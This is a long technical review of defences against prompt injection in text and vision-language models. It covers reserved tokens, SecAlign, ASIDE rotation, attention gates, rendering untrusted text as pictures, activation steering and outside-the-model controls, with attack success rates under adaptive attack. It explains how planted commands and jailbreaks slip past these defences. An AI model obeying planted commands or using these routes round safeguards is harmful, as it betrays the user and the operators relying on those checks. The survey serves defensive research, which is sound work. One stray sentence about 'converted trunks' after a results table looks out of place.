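*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested delimiters on Meta's Llama 3 8B with four sets of injected commands. Delimiters cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. A developer can prevent forgery by using a random string as the delimiter, since an attacker can't guess it. Random delimiters worked well on some sets, but on a set about mathematics tutoring, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% when the model had no defence. So even a mark that nobody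 can copy may give little protection if the model has not learned what it means.

Reserved tokens are a stronger mark. They are entries in the model's vocabulary that only the surrounding software should be able to insert. Chat services already use them as role tags, which show whether the user, a tool or the model produced a passage. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that if a user types the characters of a tag, the service can break them into ordinary tokens. Pant and colleagues call these markers forgeable too, but they can be forged only if an application lets untrusted text produce the reserved tokens.

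StruQ, as *LocalAlign* (2026) describes it, uses reserved tokens to put trusted commands and untrusted data in separate fields, and trains the model to follow only the trusted field. Its successor, SecAlign, trains on examples that contain a user's instruction and data with a planted command. Each example has two answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted command, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. On the four test sets that Zhang and colleagues used, SecAlign kept attack success between 0% and 6.9%. The current version, Meta-SecAlign, gives untrusted data its own message type.

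Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, identify a weakness in this training. A model may answer the user's question properly and then obey the planted command as well, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which words were wrong. SecOPD therefore scores every token z of the answer separately:

A = log p(z | clean data) − log p(z | attacked data)

The first probability comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which is given the data without the planted command. The second comes from the model in training, which is given the same data with the command. If the command is to add a sentence about winter, the model in training might give the word "winter" a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy might give it 0.001. Then A is about −6.2, and training makes the word much less likely. Words that answer the user's question have similar probabilities in both models,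 so training hardly changes those probabilities.

### Marks in the embeddings

Reserved tokens mark the start and end of a passage but do not change the embeddings of the words inside it. Two other methods mark every token.

Instructional segment embedding (ISE) uses a learned list of numbers for each role and adds the list for a token's role to that token's embedding. If a word's embedding were (3, 1) and the list for data were (0.5, −0.5), the model would receive (3.5, 0.5) whenever the word appeared in data.

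ASIDE instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed 90 degrees. For a list of two numbers, the rotation is

(a, b) → (−b, a)

so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector is as long as the old one and at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, which ASIDE splits into pairs and rotates pair by pair. All data words turn together, so "cat" stays as close to "dog" as before, and a trained model can reuse most of what it knows about them. The rotation adds no parameters. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing a stranger writes can undo it.

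The *ASIDE* paper reports tests on the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral model families. The researchers trained each model on about 52,000 examples of instructions and data that included no attacks, so any gain in security would come from the design. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with a plain version of each model, which had reserved tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data.

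The main measure was the separation score, which uses 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated command to each pair, once among the instructions and once in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the command when it appears among the instructions but not when it appears in the data. The test needs both positions because a model that ignored the command everywhere would otherwise look secure without separating instructions from data.

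ASIDE scored 12.3 points higher than the plain version for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 44.1 points higher for Mistral. Answer quality changed little in most cases. ISE brought no consistent improvement.

The results against attacks were more mixed. On BIPIA-text, a collection of prompt injections hidden in documents, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. On one set of attacks from the StruQ project, it only cut the average from 45.6% to 28.1%, and the effect varied greatly between models. The rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 44.3% to 43.7% for the smaller Llama 2. Qwen 3 had the largest drop, from 47.0% to 8.1%, but the plain model's rate had a standard deviation of 29.3 points over three runs, so the size of that drop is very uncertain. All these models received the same rotation, so the differences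 must come from what each one learned to do with it.

The researchers also looked for the mark inside Llama 3.1 by training a simple classifier at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. The classifier was perfect at the start with both ASIDE and ISE. In later layers its accuracy with ISE dropped to about the plain model's level, while with ASIDE it stayed higher than with any other design. Another classifier detected a pattern of activity that normally accompanies instructions. In planted commands, 39% of tokens set off this pattern in the plain model and 15% did with ASIDE.

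A further experiment showed that the rotation itself makes a difference. When the researchers gave planted commands the same unrotated embeddings as instructions and left everything else unchanged, the model followed them almost twice as often. But it still followed some commands with rotated embeddings.

ASIDE relies on the application to label text as instructions or data. This is easier for an email program, which can identify the text that came from an email, than for a general chatbot, whose users paste strangers' text among their own words. The experiments cover only single exchanges, not conversations in which a user gives new instructions after the model has read data.

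### Tests of ASIDE in 2026

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* what a model does with a command it doesn't obey. It may process the command as data, which is what separation should achieve, or it may leave the words out altogether. Both count as a success for the defence in the usual tests.

They designed 1,168 examples in which the two behaviours give different answers. In one, the user wants a list of the universities in a text, and somebody has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the insertion answers "California". A model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

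| Defence | Obeyed the inserted text | Left it out | Processed it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both obey the text and process it, or give an answer that fits no category. ASIDE made the model obey the text far less often, which supports the original paper, but also made it process the text correctly less often. In about 36% of its answers, the model with ASIDE neither processed the text as data nor left it out, compared with about 7% for SecAlign. On this test, SecAlign, which marks the edges of a passage and trains the model on attacks, worked better than ASIDE, which marks every token and uses ordinary training.

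The comparison isn't entirely fair to ASIDE. Its makers start from models that have had no instruction training and train them on a fairly small set of examples, so this training, rather than the rotation, may have caused some of the odd answers. *Semantic Overlays* therefore recommends comparing each method with its own baseline, and calculates how much of the gap between the baseline's separation score and a perfect score each method closes. A rise from 50 to 74, for example, closes 48% of the gap, which is also ASIDE's overall figure. A carefully written prompt for GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, closed 94%, although GPT-4 had also generated the test data, which may have helped it. A capable model with a weak mark seems sometimes able to separate instructions from data better than a small model with a strong mark.

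Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, found a more serious problem when they adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The adapted model almost completely lost the ability to call tools. It completed about 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other tests of agents. It also did worse than the original model when a prompt included worked examples. On difficult multiple-choice questions with five examples, it scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the original. Without examples, the two models scored about the same (71.7% and 72.0%).

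*Heads of Security* shares three authors with ASIDE, so its test is not fully independent, though those three had little reason to make ASIDE look bad. The paper tentatively attributes the losses to retraining the whole model on narrow, single-exchange data. If that is right, better training data might restore the lost abilities, and the failure is only weak evidence against rotation itself. But ASIDE needs retraining to work, and nobody could use this version as an agent.

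### How models decide who is speaking

The layer-by-layer classifiers in the ASIDE experiments show that a mark can be readable inside a model, but not that the model uses it to decide who is speaking. Ye and colleagues investigated whether it does with role probes. These classifiers still identified users' messages as coming from a user after the researchers had relabelled the messages as tool output. The probes had learned to recognise only the effect of the role tags, one of which marks the model's private reasoning.

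Ye and colleagues applied the probes to a short conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When the researchers removed every tag, the probability fell only to 83%, though it should have fallen sharply. When they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, it was 85% again. Something in the writing itself, probably phrases typical of the model's reasoning, had the same internal effect as the tag.

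Ye and colleagues compare this reliance on style to guessing a stranger's profession from their clothes and speech without checking their ID. The guess is usually right because style normally matches source, and this may be why ordinary training never forces a model to rely on the tag.

It also helps explain why a defence can do very well on a fixed set of attacks but badly against new ones. A model can resist a planted command because it recognises that the text is only data, or because it has seen similar attacks in training. Ye and colleagues think current models depend mostly on having seen similar attacks, which fails when an attacker finds a new wording.

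Schneier (2026) recommended this work in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, and a reader commented that role tags "seem like in-band signalling". The comparison fits style even better than it fits the tags, because anyone can imitate a style, while a stranger usually can't insert a genuine tag.

The probes read only one kind of pattern, mostly from the middle layers, and Ye and colleagues tested open models, not the largest commercial ones.

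### Marking and enforcing

Pant and colleagues' theorem covers models without enforced separation. They say it does not apply to a design in which each embedding carries a tag that is "preserved through all layers" and that attention cannot modify, and they credit ASIDE with "exactly the non-forgeable, architecture-level separation our result requires". ASIDE's rotation is non-forgeable, because no attacker can reproduce it by writing text. But ASIDE applies the rotation once, at the input, and nothing forces later layers to preserve it.

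A small calculation shows how the mark can disappear. Take the word with the embedding (3, 1), which becomes (−1, 3) in data. Suppose that a later step multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 4, and adds the results:

as an instruction: 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10
as data: 2 × (−1) + 4 × 3 = 10

Any step that depends only on this sum treats the two cases alike. Learning such steps is useful to a model because it needs to recognise that a word means the same thing in an instruction and in a document. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, training happened to preserve the mark fairly well, but the design did not guarantee it. ASIDE therefore doesn't meet the condition that Pant and colleagues set.

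AIR, another method listed in *Semantic Overlays*, adds the mark of origin again at every layer. This makes the origin harder to lose, but the model can still detect the mark and follow instructions in the data anyway. To enforce separation, a designer has to change what the data can do.

Zhang and colleagues attempt this by combining a mark with a limit on attention. Their application assigns every token to one of four sources: the operator, the model itself, the user or permitted data, and untrusted data. A learned offset marks the source at the input, much as in ISE. In every layer, the model then adds a number B to the score that determines how strongly one token attends to another. B is strongly negative for attention from the model's answer to untrusted text. A B of −5, for example, would multiply the raw attention weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

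This let them separate the effect of the mark from that of the limit. With both in place, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on each of the four sets. When they kept the mark but set B to zero in the finished model, success rose to between 68% and 90%, well above the rates for the original model with no defence.

This is strong evidence that the finished model relied on the limit and not on the mark. It doesn't prove that a mark alone must fail, because the model was trained with the limit in place and didn't need to learn to use the mark. Another version, given the same training against attacks but neither the mark nor the limit, kept the attacks' success rate between 0.3% and 8.6%, so training accounted for most of the improvement against these fixed attacks.

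The limit also has a serious drawback because it suppresses everything from an untrusted source, including the facts the user wants, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their training examples avoid this problem by labelling only the planted command as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. A real application could rarely identify which sentence in a web page was the attack, and if it did, it could delete that sentence. It would usually have to label the whole page as untrusted, and the model would then have trouble using any of it.

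Shilov and colleagues use a less drastic limit. Attention in each layer runs through many parallel units called heads, which tend to specialise. Some help the model follow instructions, and others copy or compare content. Heads of Security, the defence their paper is named after, learns a separate set of gates for each head. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the head's attention to each kind of source. If a head gives equal weight to the user's request and a planted command, gates of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command raise the request's share of their combined weight from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. Another head can still read the data almost normally.

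For Llama 3.3 70B, the method trains only 46,080 numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The software applies the gates at every layer according to the application's labels, so their effect can't fade during the calculation as a rotation's might. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the role-probe test, the gated model recognised tool output much better than the original did, and planted commands looked less like the user's words.

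The gates come closer to enforcement than any mark alone, but they only reduce the influence of data, by an amount set in training. With the gates, the Llama model completed 58.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 53.7% without them. In AgentDyn, another test of tool-using agents, its completion rate fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at warning users. When asked to summarise emails and report suspicious instructions, it flagged 3.1% of planted commands, down from 11.0% without the gates. The rate rose to 28.2% when the researchers left on only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, so the model evidently has to pay attention to an attack to report it.

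### Text defences under adaptive attack

*Heads of Security*, the newest of these studies, suggests that adaptive attacks still defeat most trained defences, and that limiting attention can help a great deal but does not make a model secure. Shilov and colleagues trained attacking models against several versions of GPT-OSS-20B. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 85% against a version trained with SecAlign's method and 10% against the gated version. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The fixed attacks they started from had all failed against every version of GPT-OSS-20B, so testing with those alone would have made all three look perfectly secure.

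The low rates for the gated models may partly reflect weak attackers. An attacking model learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B had very few. It succeeded only 3% of the time, while the attacker trained against SecAlign reached 10% on the same target. A better way of training attackers might raise the rate further. When Shilov and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the model's internals, it did succeed in half of the cases, though it needed about three times as much computing as against the other versions.

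Peng and colleagues found that training alone can also protect a model better than earlier results suggested. They tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and gave each attack ten tries. An attacker trained against each version succeeded in 97.9% of cases without a defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. A simpler adaptive attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 5.5% of the time, so its measured protection depended heavily on how good the attacker was. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break their model, and they don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

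SecOPD uses a fairly weak mark, and its result is about as good as that of the gates on GPT-OSS-20B. The two can't be ranked, because the tests used different models and attackers. At present, the strength of a mark is a poor guide to how well a defence will resist attacks, because so much depends on what the model learns to do with the mark.

These methods also do little about jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues report that their design reduced jailbreak success to zero on three models, but they put the jailbreak text in the untrusted channel, and a user's own request doesn't pass through that channel. Peng and colleagues state that SecOPD doesn't apply when the user is the attacker.

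## Whether separation works when the input is a picture

Text models need an added mark to distinguish one source from another. A VLM starts with something similar, because pictures enter through their own encoder and a simple classifier can distinguish visual tokens from text. Yet VLMs can still follow commands in pictures, so a separate encoder does not by itself create a separate control channel.

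Vision language models (VLMs) readily follow instructions shown as pictures of text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs short instructions, such as to write a sentence about a cat, either typed or as a picture of the words. The models followed nearly all of them in both forms.

Vision language models also come to represent text in much the same way whether it arrives as plain text or as a picture. *See the Text* (2025) compares how Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model, represents a thousand prompts in each form. After instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good answers, the two sets of representations matched more and more closely in the deeper layers.

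Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also gave the models pairs of contradictory instructions, one typed and one in a picture. All six models followed the typed instruction more often than the one in the picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about twice as often, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

### Sending untrusted text as a picture

The researchers turned this preference into a defence called Pictionary. Software converts every untrusted document or tool result into a picture of black text on a white background before the model reads it. The developer's instructions and the user's request stay as text. Of the defences tested on VLMs, this comes closest to the telephone remedy, because software outside the model controls whether content arrives as text or as a picture, and a stranger who writes an email cannot change how it arrives.

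To test it, the researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. They included attacks designed specifically for the picture version. The table gives the share of banking cases in AgentDojo in which at least one attack from the pool succeeded:

| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
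| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

CCIS protected every converted trunk in the same way, but the benefit of Pictionary depends heavily on the model. It was very large for Claude Haiku 4.5, close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and small for the two models that already resisted most attacks.

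The protection seems to come from how models are trained. Developers teach them to follow instructions mostly with text, and use pictures mainly as material to describe or answer questions about. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested this by comparing open models before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for text, but only from zero to 4.8% for pictures. They then trained three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, with no attacks in the data. The success rate of picture attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points in all three.

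This is a serious weakness, because users want models that can follow a photographed worksheet or operate a program from screenshots. Training for those abilities may weaken the preference that Pictionary relies on. The method also doesn't help when the content is already a picture, such as a scanned letter, because any command in it is already in an image, where the defence would have put it.

Success on ordinary customer-service tasks fell slightly, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 mini lost 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9, while Kimi-K2.6 lost none. An edit to a program has to match the existing code exactly, so one misread character can make it fail.

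None of this makes pictures a safer way to receive forbidden requests. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues point out that refusing harmful content and following instructions are different behaviours, and that both tend to be weaker for pictures. This tendency varies. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compares visual and textual versions of the same jailbreaks on six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more vulnerable to the visual version of an encoded request, which succeeded 40.9% of the time. But when requests were expressed as analogies, visual attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for textual ones.

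### Training a ranking that covers pictures

Sansoterra and colleagues left the inputs unchanged and trained the model to follow a ranking of sources, known as an instruction hierarchy. Each of their 7,192 text examples paired a system rule with a user request, and half of the requests broke the rule. A small program checked each answer, and the model earned a reward for following the request when it was compatible with the rule and for following the rule when it was not.

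The researchers made a second set by turning each user request into a picture of clean black text, while the rule stayed typed. A third set drew half of its examples from each version. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on each set and tested them on three kinds of jailbreak. The figures are rates of full compliance, and all the trained models also received a safety prompt:

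| Model and training | Request shown as text in the picture | Request divided between picture and text | Request the model must decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 27.97% | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| 4B, safety prompt only | 13.81% | 27.0% | 21.62% |
| 4B, text-only training | 9.84% | 11.2% | 29.15% |
| 4B, image-only training | 8.45% | 7.4% | 9.82% |
| 4B, mixed training | 0% | 5.4% | 8.08% |
| 8B, untrained | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% |
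| 8B, safety prompt only | 0% | 11.4% | 10.62% |
| 8B, text-only training | 0% | 5.4% | 17.63% |
| 8B, image-only training | 0% | 4.2% | 19.25% |
| 8B, mixed training | 0% | 4.4% | 15.34% |

Mixed training worked very well for the smaller model on the first two tests, even though it included no harmful requests. The training had to include pictures whose requests conflicted with the rule. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained the 4B model only on pictures whose requests fitted the rule, it refused all the requests shown as text but still complied with 22.6% of the divided ones.

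Results were weaker on the decoding test. Text-only training raised the 4B model's rate from 11.2% to 29.15%, but the safety prompt alone raised it to 21.62%. For the 8B model, the prompt alone did better than any of the three kinds of training.

The decoding figures leave out requests that the model failed to decode, which could distort the comparison. The 8B model failed to decode 22.8% of cases with the prompt alone and 4.8% after mixed training. But its compliance rate over all cases was still lower with the prompt alone (8.2%) than after mixed training (14.6%). If the trained model had complied as rarely as the prompted one with the requests it decoded, its overall rate would have been about 10%, so better decoding accounts for less than a third of the difference.

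Strict scoring also makes the results look better than they are, since only a 5 out of 5 counts as a successful attack. On divided requests, the 8B model with mixed training received a 5 in 4.4% of cases and a 4 in another 20%. The combined rate of 24.4% is less than half the 52.8% for the prompt alone, so training still helped a great deal, but the model gave away something harmful far more often than the table shows. In a sample of 100 responses, the AI scorer also missed 12 of the 43 that people judged unsafe.

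The baseline was also unstable. In three further runs, the untrained 8B model complied with 29.0% to 31.4% of divided requests, more than twice the 13.2% in the main results. Its 38.6% rate over three tries therefore reflects these higher single-run rates as well as the repetition. The model with mixed training complied with 4.2% to 4.8% per run and 7.0% over three tries.

Sansoterra and colleagues then ran more realistic tests on the 8B model. On MemeSafetyBench, which uses real memes, the untrained model complied with 15.23% of harmful requests. A safety prompt cut this to 0.40% and mixed training to 0.02%, so the prompt accounted for nearly all of the reduction. After mixed training, the model still completed 98.96% of safe requests, compared with 91.18% after text-only training.

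The gains were smaller on SafeArena, a test of agents that carry out tasks on websites. Harmful requests succeeded 26.0% of the time with the untrained model, 23.2% with a safety prompt and 18.0% after mixed training. The agent completed only 24.0% of safe tasks both before and after training, so the trained version still completed harmful tasks about three quarters as often as safe ones.

### What the ranking leaves out

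This method has two levels, system and user, and puts pictures in the user level rather than in a separate channel. Of the four cases in the table, the training addresses the one where a user puts a forbidden request in a picture, but not the one where a stranger puts a command there.

This training might even make strangers' commands more effective. Half of the training examples reward the model for carrying out a harmless request, and in the image set that request is in a picture. *Render Before Reading* found that similar training made injected commands succeed more often. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the effect may not carry over. Sansoterra and colleagues tested harmful requests from users, so their results don't settle whether it does.

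The model can also recognise the ranking without acting on it. After mixed training, the 8B model compared the system's rules with the user's request in its written reasoning in all 500 divided cases, according to another AI model that read the reasoning. The 8B model still complied fully in 22 of them. In one case, it decoded harmful content and noted that it should refuse it, but then decided that a fictional setting made the request acceptable.

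In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models to do almost the opposite. In part of their data, a picture shows a visible task, such as classifying a restaurant review, and the user asks the model only to copy the words. Training rewards the model for copying the task without doing it, which is how a model should treat instructions that are data.

Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes classified the review when it should have copied the text. Training raised its benchmark score from 78.73% to 89.31%. However, the benchmark also covers many ordinary instructions, and a version trained without the planted tasks reached 88.35%, so the overall score gives little idea of how often planted tasks still succeed.

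A useful VLM has to learn both to carry out tasks shown in a picture and to treat them only as text. It should do the task in the picture when a student types "answer question 3", and copy the question out when the student asks for a transcription. The right response depends on the typed request, so the model has to read that request correctly.

### Adjusting the model's internal state

Other researchers leave the training alone and correct the model's activations, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer, while it runs. A common method is to find a direction in which pictures shift these numbers and subtract some of that shift.

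Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared such methods. To find the effect of a picture, they ran the same prompt with and without one and took the difference, Δh. Averaging over many prompts with harmless pictures gave a typical direction d, scaled to length one. The defence then changes an activation h to

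h′ = h − ‖Δh‖d

where ‖Δh‖ is the size of the push for the current prompt. If a picture moves the activation by 10 units, the defence moves it back by 10 units along d.

In a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, harmless pictures and jailbreak pictures pushed activations in almost the same direction (similarity 0.949, where 1 means identical), but the jailbreak pictures pushed them further. In every model tested, this direction partly overlapped with one that separates text prompts the model refuses from those it answers. Adding any picture seems to move these models some way towards answering, which supports the idea that a picture can weaken refusal without containing a command.

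The researchers then took 63 jailbreak prompts that LLaVA had refused as plain text. With the pictures added, it refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the typical push raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 15.9%. The improvement therefore came from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model in general.

The full audit covered five models at three layers each, or fifteen combinations. It compared five candidates:

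- the typical push from a picture;
- a direction calculated from text prompts that the model refused or answered;
- the difference between the pushes from jailbreak and harmless pictures;
- a typed instruction to ignore the image;
- a random direction, as a control.

Yin and colleagues counted how often each candidate was undefeated, meaning that no other candidate did better on both refusals and ordinary questions. The typed instruction was undefeated in nine of the fifteen combinations, the typical push and the jailbreak difference in seven each, and the text-based direction in two. The random direction was also undefeated in two, so this was a lenient standard.

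No candidate worked best on every model. The typical push did best on Pixtral-12B, the typed instruction on Qwen2.5-VL, and the jailbreak difference on Qwen2-VL-2B. Directions also did not transfer between models. Those for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly at right angles, and using one model's direction in the other restored almost no refusals.

The typed instruction lowered scores on a multiple-choice test about pictures by only 1.4 points on average, so the models probably did not follow it literally. It may have worked more like a general reminder to be careful.

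The size of all these effects depends on how refusals are counted. In the main results, an answer counted as a refusal if it had a standard refusal phrase at the start. When another AI model judged the answers instead, the tested models refused 81% to 95% of the prompts before any defence, and the average benefit of subtracting the typical push fell from 41 points to 8. The attackers also did not adapt to the defence, and Yin and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the direction could make a picture that pushes the activations another way.

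*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to commands that strangers hide in pictures, video and audio. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that makes it stick to its user's instructions, and found that this direction can coincide with one that makes the model less useful. ARGUS therefore tries to detect an injected command first, adjusts the activations only when it finds one, and checks the result afterwards.

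These methods resemble the filters that removed 2,600 Hz from callers' speech. They remove a known component of the picture, but the rest can still affect the answer.

*Erase the Injected Region* (2026) trains a model to ignore instructions planted in a picture, video or recording. In the test pictures, the command is a block of text along one side, and the same fixed set is used for every defence, so the results don't measure how well the method would work against an adaptive attacker.

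### Defences against altered pixels

Changing a model's activations may be more useful against adversarial perturbations than ranking instructions. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a defence with one part for text and another for pictures. With the text part alone, attacks using altered images succeeded 46.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 45.71% against LLaVA-OneVision. With both parts, the rates were 4.60% and 14.78%.

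*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) starts from the finding that an attack often depends on a few visual tokens. The defence estimates how strongly each token affects the model's internal state and masks the most influential ones. It greatly reduced attack success while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. The paper leaves adaptive attackers, who might spread the effect over more tokens, to future work.

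One defence has been tested against adaptive attacks, but it works outside the VLM and does not separate its inputs. *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small detector that examines the text and the picture together and blocks prompts it classifies as malicious. CLIP, a widely used model that represents pictures and captions in the same space, converts the text and the picture into 768 numbers each, and a three-layer network classifies the combined 1,536 numbers. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.41% of the time. The detector let through between 96.33% and 100% of harmless prompts, depending on the test.

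A detector that looks at pictures has the same kind of weakness as the model it protects. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's test of its own detector, Llama Guard 3 Vision. Small changes to the images raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%. Like Bell's guard circuit, a detector protects only as long as attackers cannot produce a signal that gets past it.

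*Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports that images altered to control one VLM seldom work on another, whether they are made with its own method or with three older ones. Models differ in their encoders, projectors and attention patterns, so a change computed for one may have little effect on another. Developers who keep a model's internals private therefore get some protection.

### Marks on pictures and ways of joining them

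No published VLM seems to mark image embeddings by origin in its architecture, as *ASIDE* does for text. ASIDE rotates the embeddings that a model looks up for words, and visual tokens never go through that lookup.

A designer could rotate visual tokens as well. Rotating all of them would add little, because the model can already distinguish them from text. The rotation would have to label each picture by who supplied it, and a screenshot would need a separate label for each region. The model would also need training to act on these labels, which was the harder part with text.

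Researchers have also done little to find out whether the method of joining pictures to text affects security. Fox and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, which inserts visual tokens into the text sequence, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention. They altered pictures from a set of 500 questions and measured how many answers each model still got right:

| Largest change to any colour value | LLaVA-1.5 (token insertion) | Llama 3.2 Vision (cross-attention) |
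|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 of 255 steps | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 of 255 steps | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 of 255 steps | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 of 255 steps | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 of 255 steps | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues emphasise that Llama lost fewer points than LLaVA under the stronger attacks, but Llama also started with a much lower score. Meta reports 75.2% for the same model on the full test, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own set-up caused the low starting score. With a change of two steps, the number of correct answers fell by 8% for LLaVA and 15% for Llama. Llama's fell by a smaller proportion only with the largest changes, which a person would notice at once.

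The models also differ in size, encoder and training, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of cross-attention even with a normal baseline. It measures wrong answers about pictures, not jailbreaks or injected commands. Nobody appears to have published a proper test. That would mean training both designs on the same data, as Suharitdamrong and colleagues did to study how models represent pictures, and then attacking them with planted commands and altered pixels.

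### Attacks on agents that use a screen

Developers' own tests of agents that operate a computer or browser are closer to everyday use. These agents often work from screenshots, so a command planted on a page can reach them as pixels.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often a single attack succeeded against models using a computer. With extended thinking, the rate was 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% for Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview used a browser without additional safeguards, attackers succeeded in 1 of 148 cases. With only one success, the true browser rate could easily be several times higher or lower, but the improvement over the earlier models in computer use is far too large to be chance.

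Attackers still succeed more often when they keep trying. VentureBeat reports that persistent attackers got past the defences of Opus 4.6 more than half the time. On ART, a benchmark that covered 14 models, the attack success rate against Mythos Preview rose from 0.6% with one attempt to 4.8% with a hundred. After a hundred attempts, the rate against the most vulnerable model, one of Google's Gemini models, was 75.6%.

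Developers report further progress in newer system cards, the reports they publish with their models. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest gains in agent safety it measured were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

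Refusal of forbidden requests does not necessarily improve at the same pace. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. How an injection reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

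The computer-use and browser rates cover whole environments, where a planted command may arrive as page text or in a screenshot, so they don't measure the risk from pictures alone. Anthropic and OpenAI keep most details of their models' architecture private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training, filters or some change in how the models handle different inputs.

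## Whether control can be moved outside the model, and at what cost

The defences above mostly try to influence how a model treats what it reads. Some researchers instead leave the model as it is, assume that an attacker will eventually fool it, and put the authority to act in ordinary software around it. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, so defenders should expect it to succeed and restrict what an agent may do afterwards. CERT.at also wants the controls outside the model, ideally in hard-coded software. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that an attacker can get an agent to do anything that its user can.

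This approach is the closest counterpart to common-channel signalling. CCIS exchanges acted on messages that callers could not write, and software in the designs below similarly follows a plan that a stranger's text or picture cannot rewrite. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on using one of these designs in companies, notes that the protection works even for a model whose internals are inaccessible, where methods such as ASIDE cannot be used.

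### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an assistant made of two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment.

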